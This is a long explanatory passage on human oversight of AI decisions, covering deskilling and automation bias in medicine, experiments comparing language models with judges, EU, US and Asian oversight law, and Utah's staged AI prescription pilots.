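A doctor can catch an AI's mistakes only if she can still do the task herself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, is the best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that began using AI at the end of 2021 to find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres began using AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

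A fall of six percentage points would be serious, because missed growths can become cancers. The doctors' skill may have fallen, but probably by less than that, because the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even in the examinations that used AI, detection was only 25.3%, lower than before the centres had it. Since AI usually increases detection in randomized trials, this suggests that the later patients had fewer growths or that the doctors had less time.

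A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, then compare how well both groups work when neither has it. It would need to run longer than three months to show whether any decline was a temporary lapse in attention or a lasting loss of skill, which would matter much more.

### Remedies

Showing people an AI's reasons has done little to help them notice when it is wrong. In a 2023 study in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. A deliberately biased AI reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the AI was using, which were often irrelevant, it still reduced their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found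 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not the answer was correct.

Showing people the AI's confidence works slightly better. In a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, seeing the AI's confidence led people to follow the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. This agrees with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

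Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways to make people stop and think, such as delaying the advice. People accepted wrong advice less often with these measures than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they liked the measures less. Someone who has already committed to an answer may also be reluctant to give it up, as the kidney specialists were when they saw GPT-5's suggestions. Deciding first is therefore a better remedy for a doctor who trusts the AI too much than for one who trusts it too little.

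The best-tested remedy for algorithm aversion is to give people a little control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points. Their own forecasts had been worse than the model's, so using it more made them more accurate. A hospital could similarly let doctors adjust an insulin dose within narrow limits, but this doesn't work for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to give a blood thinner.

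The effect of holding people to account depends on what they have to answer for. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before. Voters are more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a crime than about one who was jailed unnecessarily, so the election gave judges a reason to be cautious but not to be accurate.

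Training is promising but mostly untested in this setting. The lead author of the study with imaginary patients says in Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) that training in critical thinking makes people less likely to believe in treatments that don't work. Nobody in that study received such training, so the study doesn't show whether it would help doctors notice an AI's mistakes. Angelova and colleagues also suggest teaching judges which extra facts to consider, but they haven't tested this.

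Feedback alone is not enough to teach people when to overrule the system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they were told after each case whether they were right, and considerably worse in experiments where they weren't. But the doctors with the imaginary patients also learned the result after every case, and they still believed the labels. They might have done better with a running count of how many treated patients in each group had recovered. A hospital could produce this count from its own records, though it would have to wait for the outcomes.

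Having doctors work without AI some of the time may not be enough to prevent loss of skill. The Polish doctors performed 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without AI, and the fall in detection was in those 648. If AI did cause the fall, working without it almost half the time did not prevent it.

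## Cases on which experts disagree about the right answer

It is harder to say whether a doctor was right to overrule a system in the triage case from Ravichandran and colleagues. A car has injured a thief and, less seriously, the bystander who tried to stop him. Suppose only one surgeon is available, and waiting adds 30 percentage points to the thief's risk of death and 20 to the bystander's. Two medics can accept both figures and still disagree about whom to treat first. One would choose the thief because he is in more danger, while the other thinks a man hurt while helping shouldn't have to wait behind the person who caused the trouble.

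Accuracy can't settle their disagreement, so researchers need another way to compare a medic with an AI system.

### Judging a decision without an agreed answer

One possible standard is consistency, meaning that the same facts always lead to the same choice. A hospital can test this by presenting a case twice, or by changing the patients' names. These tests can reveal decisions affected by carelessness or mood, but they can't show which principle is right, because a system that always makes thieves wait is as consistent as one that always goes by medical need.

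Fairness between cases is more demanding, because it requires a good reason for treating two patients differently. A medic who would treat the thief second but a badly hurt drunk driver first has to explain why theft counts and drunk driving doesn't. She also has to explain how she knows that he is a thief, since at the roadside she has only somebody's word for it, and a court would hold a trial before punishing him. Both problems count against letting blame affect treatment, but they don't settle the matter. A medic could answer both by making all wrongdoers wait, but only when their guilt was obvious.

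A decision can also be legitimate because of how people reached it. In 1997 the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed four conditions for rationing health care fairly: those in charge publish their decisions and reasons, they rely on reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant, they let people challenge the result, and someone enforces the other three conditions. A hospital could largely meet these conditions by consulting staff and patients and then publishing a rule that the patient in most danger goes first. An appeal would come too late for either injured man, so people would need to challenge the rule before the accident.

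Procedure matters in court too. *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence* criticizes the common assumption that an AI could replace a judge if it produced the same decisions and justifications, because a legal process produces more than these. But concern for procedure can also favour using an AI. Once a hospital has properly adopted a rule, a system might follow it more faithfully than a medic who privately thinks the thief should wait.

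The remaining test, which DARPA chose for In the Moment, is agreement with someone's values, and the question is whose.

### Whose values should count

The medic has a claim because she must answer for the decision. But if the system copies her, the thief's treatment depends on which medic's profile it happens to use, and he had no say in that.

Patients have the strongest claim to make a decision when it mainly affects them, as when a woman with kidney failure refuses dialysis. In the accident case, each man may well want to be treated first, and the surgeon can't satisfy both.

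An institution can set one priority for everyone and answer for it publicly. But its interests may differ from its patients'. For example, an army hospital might give priority to soldiers who can soon return to duty, whatever their injuries.

The public pays for many hospitals, and any member of it could be the next person hit by a car. Its difficulty is that it doesn't have a single opinion. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separate several ways in which a model could reflect people who disagree:

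- A *steerable* model takes on whatever perspective someone specifies. In the Moment's systems are of this kind, because they match one person at a time.
- A *distributional* model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.
- An *Overton* model, named after the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers.

Suppose 70% of the public would treat the thief first. A steerable model would follow the view of whichever person it was matched to. A distributional model would choose at random, treating the thief first 70% of the time and the bystander first otherwise. This would match the split in public opinion, but two thieves with identical injuries could get different treatment on the same night. Always following the majority would prevent this, but then the other 30% would never affect a decision. Sorensen and colleagues see distributional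 models mainly as a way to simulate or study a population, and accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

An Overton model would give the medic the arguments for each patient and leave the choice to her. This suits a system that advises, but not one that has to choose between the two men itself.

Current models may also represent groups poorly. Ravichandran and colleagues asked models to answer opinion polls as people of a certain region, education or income would. Llama-3.3-70B picked the right answer 58.6% of the time without being given the group and 58.8% of the time with it. For people with incomes of at least $100,000, its score fell from 70% to 56% when it was given the group.

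US judges often interpret a law by asking how an ordinary speaker would understand its words, and a few have put that question to a language model. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's and found at best a moderate correlation, so asking a model is not yet a substitute for asking the public. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

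When the choice is between patients, the institution's claim seems strongest, as long as it publishes its priorities and the public can change them. The thief would then come first if the hospital had adopted the rule about danger, but no hospital can write a rule for every case.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, whose content is fixed in advance, from a *standard*, whose content the decision-maker works out case by case. For example, "Operate first on the patient with the highest injury score" is a rule, while "Operate first on the patient with the strongest claim" is a standard.

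Under the rule, everyone can predict that the thief will go first. But the rule also sends a patient to surgery first when his injuries are too severe for any operation to save him. The standard lets a medic avoid that mistake, but it also lets her make the thief wait because she dislikes thieves.

*Formalists* believe that judges should decide by applying the law as written and following earlier rulings. *Legal realists* reply that judges also respond to fairness, policy and the people in front of them, and many realists think this is often good. Language models have revived the formalist hope of removing subjectivity from judging, which Coan and Surden (2025) trace back at least to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham.

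### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal closely based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied forces that committed atrocities, and a lower court had convicted him of aiding their crimes. The appeal depended on whether the law required his help to be "specifically directed" at those crimes.

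The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which supported the conviction, and the others received one that required it. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character was meant to be legally irrelevant, although a judge could perhaps have taken remorse as evidence of his intent.

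*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran then gave GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The last column is calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| | Earlier ruling supports conviction, sympathetic defendant | Earlier ruling supports conviction, unsympathetic defendant | Earlier ruling counts against conviction, both defendants |
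| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% | about 76% |
| Law students | 91% | 92% | about 60% |
| Judges | 40% | 100% | about 86% |

When the earlier ruling supported conviction, every judge upheld the unsympathetic man's conviction and most judges overturned the sympathetic man's. GPT-4o and the students treated the two men almost alike. The judges' figures are rough because there were only 31 judges, divided among the four versions.

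GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling less strictly than this contrast suggests. It upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the ruling favoured the defendant. The ruling was persuasive rather than binding, so this wasn't necessarily an error. Posner and Saran suspect that the model had learned from real cases that appeal courts usually uphold convictions.

They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges consider how sympathetic a defendant is, but sympathy had no effect on its decisions. They also asked it to take a legal realist's approach to the case with a sympathetic defendant and a ruling that supported conviction. It still upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons for following the law.

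Newer models gave mixed results. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as the judges had, and GPT-4.1 did so at one of two randomness settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder on him at one setting. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model tested, followed the earlier ruling and showed no effect of sympathy. Some of the difference from GPT-4o may be because it could read only summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out subtle details about the defendant.

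### A car accident

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a case more typical of a US judge's work than a war crimes appeal. A woman was badly hurt while a friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her recover the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

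The researchers told some judges they sat in Wyoming, which has a rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. They told others they sat in South Dakota, which has a standard of applying the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took that to be the state where both friends lived at the time. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic.

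Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5.

| | Judges who chose the expected law | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wyoming's rule | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota's standard | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |
| Total | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 (100%) |

Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or GPT-5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the expected law every time, compared with 92% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for GPT-4o, and only 50% for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1.

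GPT-4.1 always chose the law of the state where the friends lived instead of applying the required rule. This gave the expected answer in every South Dakota case and the wrong one in every Wyoming case.

The 200 runs of GPT-5 show how reliably one model handles eight versions of one case, so they are not equivalent to decisions by 200 judges. All these models are also at least a generation old, although the trend up to Gemini 3 Pro was towards stricter application of the law.

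### Better judges or worse ones

The results may show that AI applies the law more faithfully than judges do. A defendant's charm shouldn't decide whether he goes to prison, and a judge who lets it treats similar people differently. Many of the judges in the accident case also made mistakes. Of the 26 who departed from the expected answer in South Dakota, 14 relied on the friends living in different states, although the driver had moved only after the accident. Those judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they would probably do better in a real court.

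On the other reading, the models miss things that judges rightly consider. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard had only one correct answer, since it lets judges weigh several connections to each state. If they are right, some of the 26 departures were reasonable uses of discretion, and the 52% figure makes the judges look worse than they were. The Wyoming rule, which only three judges failed to apply, would then be the clearest test of whether judges follow the law.

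Some judges may also have wanted to keep the cap from limiting a badly injured woman's damages. Only 31% of the judges applied it, compared with the 46% who would have done so under the expected answers. Two of the three Wyoming judges who broke the rule used a public policy exception to avoid the cap. But a wish to compensate her fully can't explain all 29 departures in the two states, because 10 of them reduced her damages. Mistakes and a sense of justice probably both played a part.

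Posner and Saran also argue against AI judges on the grounds that GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students did, and hardly anyone thinks students make better judges than judges do. But students could be better than judges at following an earlier ruling and worse at the rest of the job, such as deciding which witness to believe. The comparison with students also fits newer models less well. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, though they differed from the judges' by about 60.

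In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, the philosopher Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to AI judges even if they could predict perfectly what a good judge would decide. Their predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts, and a litigant may reasonably want a decision that somebody reached for legal reasons. But the explanations that human judges gave in the war crimes experiment were not a reliable guide to how they had decided. None of the judges mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have influenced many of their decisions.

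In the thief's case, the two readings lead to different triage systems. A formalist system would apply the hospital's rule about danger and ignore the theft. A system that imitated experienced medics might identify a patient as beyond saving when the rule about injury scores did not, but it might also make thieves wait. The experiments don't suggest that designers could easily copy the medics' judgement about who can be saved without also copying their treatment of thieves. Designers could instead write an exception for patients whom surgery can't help, which would keep the medics' opinions about thieves out of the system.

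### What disagreement is good for

If judges and medics sometimes depart from the usual answer, others can see what happens and reconsider. For example, in 2019, after the accident experiment had ended, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap for violating the right to a jury trial. Courts in other states have rejected similar caps, some because the caps left victims with too little compensation. A system that had learned to apply every cap without question would not have raised the issue, though lawyers still could have.

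Disagreement also limits the damage from a shared moral mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 cases like the thief's, and 70% of medics favour treating whoever is in most danger first, while 30% favour making wrongdoers wait. People will eventually agree on one of these views, with a 70% chance that it is the majority's. A single system follows the majority view in every case, while each medic follows their own.

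| View that people later accept | Chance | Wrong decisions by the system | Wrong decisions by the medics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat by danger | 70% | 0 | 300 |
| Make wrongdoers wait | 30% | 1,000 | 700 |
| Average | | 300 | 420 |

Because the medics disagree, they avoid the worst result, in which every decision is wrong. But on average, more patients get the wrong treatment.

The main objection to variety among judges is that it makes people's fates depend on who happens to decide. In the South Dakota cases where the accident happened in Kansas, 16 judges would have given the injured woman $750,000 and nine would have given her $250,000. She could hardly be expected to accept $500,000 less on the grounds that such variety is good for the law.

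Using AI doesn't entirely remove this dependence. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 gave opposite answers in every Wyoming case, so the court's choice of model would have decided the woman's damages. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, therefore calls the choice of a language model "an exercise of legal judgment". But a court system could choose a model once, in public, for every case, whereas judges are assigned case by case and litigants can rarely challenge an assignment just because another judge would be kinder.

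The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner, at a lecture in April 2026, said he wanted a human to flip the coin in a close case "so we can argue about it". He also pointed out that judges belong to institutions that respond to political and social pressure. Voters can influence who becomes a judge, but it isn't obvious how they would influence a model.

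However, people can argue about a rule as well as about a person's decision. Appeal courts already turn disagreement between judges into law that applies to everyone. The Kansas court did this openly, and its ruling helped every later plaintiff, whereas a trial judge who quietly avoided the cap would have helped only one. A hospital could have its medics argue about blame when it writes the triage rule, let a system or a medic apply the rule, and review the cases where staff thought the result was wrong. This would preserve much of the value of disagreement without making the thief's treatment depend on who was on duty. It would work less well for a case nobody had foreseen, because someone would have to choose before there was time to argue.

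## What laws and pilot schemes allow

A hospital that wanted a system to apply its triage rule without a medic deciding each case would also need the law to allow it. Few laws ban outright the use of AI to make serious decisions. Most require a person to be involved, but they differ on what that person must do.

### When a score counts as the decision

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. An organization can still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest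 the result and ask for a human to step in. Decisions based on health data require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and a man with severe chest pain is unlikely to be able to consider a consent form carefully.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every refusal its computer produces. Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a token check doesn't count, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

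The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had turned down an applicant with a poor score, and SCHUFA refused to tell the applicant how it had weighed the data. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either company, since the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have to say. In a second case, in 2025, the court held that people can demand an understandable account of how such a system used their data.

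By similar reasoning, an order for a blood thinner that doctors almost always approve could itself count as the decision, even if a doctor clicks the button. But a court might treat a hospital's own software differently, because the patient could at least ask the hospital for an explanation.

The SCHUFA test depends on how people behave, not on their job titles, so it is hard to satisfy by adding a token employee. But the court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much, and the test doesn't depend on whether people are right when they depart from it. Bank staff who overruled the score at random would therefore look more independent, even though their decisions would be worse.

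### What an overseer must be able to do

The EU's AI Act covers a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes credit scoring, emergency triage of patients, and tools that help judges interpret facts and law. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- stay aware of automation bias
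- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Organizations that use the systems must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most such cases, nobody may act on a match until two people have separately confirmed it.

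For other uses, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, a "switch" can be enough, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR mainly concerns whether there is a "gate". A system that ordered the scanner queue by itself might therefore satisfy Article 14 if trained staff could watch it and change the order. It might still need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many of the system's errors an overseer must catch. A hospital could train its doctors on automation bias, give them a working stop button and never find out whether they use it at the right times.

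None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

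### Decision support in the United States

Since 2016, American law has excluded some software that advises health professionals from the definition of a medical device, so its makers don't need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January, gives the agency's current interpretation. To qualify, the software mustn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them. The training provider CITI Program summarizes the FDA's position as allowing exempt software to inform or influence a clinician's decision, but not to replace or direct her judgement.

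The FDA used to hold that software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from the device rules. Under the new guidance, it won't enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency doesn't define this term.

Without that definition, a system that has no record of the man's chest pain moving to his back could classify a blood thinner as the only appropriate treatment and show the doctor nothing else. A list would at least have included the torn aorta. The new policy therefore removes a safeguard when the system wrongly rules out the alternatives.

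The exemption also assumes that a doctor who can review the system's reasons will do so and notice any errors. An emergency doctor may not have time to read them, and a good explanation doesn't guarantee that the system asked for the facts that mattered.

American law also allows software to replace a doctor's judgement, but the developer must first provide direct evidence of its accuracy. In 2018 the FDA authorized eye-screening software of the kind used in Wolf's diabetes trial. In a separate trial with about 900 patients, the software correctly identified roughly 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. Exempt decision-support software can reach hospitals without such a trial, on the assumption that a doctor will catch its mistakes.

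### Human judgement over weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised defences against sudden missile attacks, because an attack may be over before anyone could approve each shot.

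A commander can therefore exercise her judgement beforehand, by choosing where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon. The directive requires realistic testing of the weapon but not of the commander's judgement. It also relies on the assumption that a decision made at launch will still be sound when the weapon fires. That would be false if, as in Sparrow's example, the soldiers were trying to surrender by then.

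The directive concerns the use of force, so it wouldn't prevent an army from giving medical triage to one of In the Moment's systems.

### Asia and Britain

Several Asian countries have recently adopted or proposed rules on human oversight of AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to have people supervise it and to meet other safety and transparency duties. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, describes a proposal in Malaysia and a law in Vietnam. The Malaysian proposal would create a right to human review by someone with the authority and competence to overrule the machine. The Vietnamese law bans anyone from obstructing or disabling the means by which people control AI.

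On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he plans to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and his call creates no rule about individual decisions. Britain has loosened its rules on those decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets organizations automate serious ones in more circumstances than the GDPR does, provided people can contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

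### The ability that oversight rules assume

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by an algorithm, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argued that all three approaches rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, and that the evidence suggests people mostly can't.

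He also thought such rules could do harm. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer critics by pointing to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. If she misses one, the agency can blame her, even though it chose the algorithm.

Research on bail supports much of this. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a rule guaranteeing their right to override would have protected those overrides. But people do better at some tasks. The World Economic Forum article cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time and were right in nearly nine out of ten of those cases. The hospitals would have missed hundreds of blood clots if they had relied on the tool alone. The figure covers only scans where the radiologists and the tool disagreed,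 so it leaves out any clots that both missed. Even so, it is strong evidence that the radiologists' oversight was worthwhile.

Green's criticism is therefore too sweeping as a claim about people in general, but it is a good objection to laws that require oversight without checking whether it works. He proposed requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight does what they claim. The public would then get to review and approve the plan. A hospital could gather such evidence by giving doctors some cases in which it knows the system is wrong and counting how many errors they catch.

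Even if they caught very few, the hospital would need separate evidence of how the system performs before letting it decide alone, because it might be too inaccurate to use in any role. Utah has tried to collect this kind of evidence.

### Utah's first pilot

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can agree with a profession's regulator to relax state rules for one company's product. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended up to twice, by a year each time. The office can end it at any time.

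The first medical agreement, with the company Doctronic, covers the renewal of existing prescriptions. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine, and the system checks the label against a national prescription database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

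The system can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. But the original list of 192 medicines includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Renewing a blood thinner for someone who has taken it safely for years is a much easier decision than starting one in an emergency, but a renewal could still do serious harm if the patient forgot to mention a recent bleed.

The system was supposed to gain independence in three phases. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients, review every renewal after it was issued for the next 1,000 patients, and then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%.

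In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked in a letter for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained, among other things, about how late the board had learned of the agreement (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered the next day that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill, and the pilot continued.

The state later made the first phase stricter. Doctors must now approve 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move to the next phase, so good results with allergy tablets don't count towards heart drugs. The office also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which controls the heart's rhythm.

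About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company rated the disagreements between its system and the doctors as carrying moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. The pilot was still in its first phase, and the office had no robust evidence that patients benefited. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, added that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious.

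A doctor checked each of the system's renewals, so these results don't show what would happen without that check. They are still a reasonable basis for deciding whether to test the system without it.

### First prescriptions without a doctor

A second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year pilot on 5 October 2026 in which AI chooses a new treatment. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), adults with acne verify their identity, give consent, fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, they receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

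The system can choose only from a short list of creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. Patients can contact a doctor at any time.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
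| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number given | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor | Rest of the year |

Under this timetable, the third stage can't begin before 28 December 2026. To advance, the system must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. After a severe incident, the company must tell the state within 24 hours and return to having doctors approve everything.

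The second stage is replacement, because the prescription takes effect before any doctor has considered the case. The state still requires each prescription to carry the name and licence of a human doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that doctors in the renewal pilots approve every refill "either directly or through the protocol" they set for the system. A doctor who approves a refill only through the protocol has judged a general policy without considering the individual patient. A doctor whose name is on prescriptions she has never seen could easily become the person Elish describes, who takes the blame for a machine she barely controlled.

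Utah has tried to prevent this by making the companies answerable as well. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm its AI causes, so a harmed patient would have someone to sue. Companies must also insure themselves against the AI's mistakes or be able to cover the cost themselves.

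Federal law is less settled, and Utah can't waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether anyone but a licensed human may prescribe the drugs. The exemption for decision support doesn't seem to apply, because the system analyses pictures and, from the second stage, acts without first advising a professional. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme. The legal basis for such pilots may therefore depend on regulators continuing not to intervene.

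### What staged autonomy measures

Hospitals give trainee doctors independence in stages. Trainees first work under close supervision and later treat patients alone, once senior doctors have seen enough of their work. Utah officials have considered licensing AI in a similar way, with a "digital residency" that the state would monitor. They say pilots move forward "on evidence, not on schedule", and a system that misses its target stays at its current stage.

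A limited pilot is better than allowing or banning AI on the basis of its test scores, because the evidence comes from the patients and the task in question. It also limits how many people a bad system can harm. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law who also advises the state of Utah, says the shortage of providers in rural areas is a reason to take the state's prescription renewal pilot seriously (*Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Freeman Spogli Institute, Stanford).

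The scheme's value depends on what it measures. Utah's main measure is how often the AI agrees with doctors, which automation bias could inflate. A doctor may also approve a cream that she wouldn't have chosen herself. Having her choose a treatment before she sees the AI's answer, at least for a sample of patients, would be more informative. Even then, agreement couldn't show that the AI was better than the doctors, and a correct disagreement would count against the AI. The most useful measure would be whether patients' skin improved as much as it does under a dermatologist.

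The samples are also small. If the system agreed with doctors on 95 of the first 100 patients, its long-run agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of those patients came to serious harm, the true risk could still be as high as 3%, or 0.6% after 500 patients without serious harm. These limits matter less for acne creams, which rarely cause serious harm, but for the same reason a record without serious harm is weak evidence that the system chooses well.

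Monthly samples find common errors quickly but can take months to find rare ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are seriously wrong. A 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of the five (1 − 0.9⁵). Over six months the chance rises to 96%, but by then 30 patients have had the wrong drug. The extra review of side effects would find some of these errors sooner, but not those where the patient was given a cream that had no effect.

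Acne suits this method because a patient can stop using a cream if a doctor finds a mistake a week later, but a week would be far too late for a patient with a torn aorta. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has kept emergency care out of the pilots so far because it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. A hospital that wanted to try staged autonomy on chest pain could safely copy only the first stage. It could run the system on every patient, let doctors make all the decisions, and compare the system's answers with the doctors' decisions once scans and later illness had shown which were correct.
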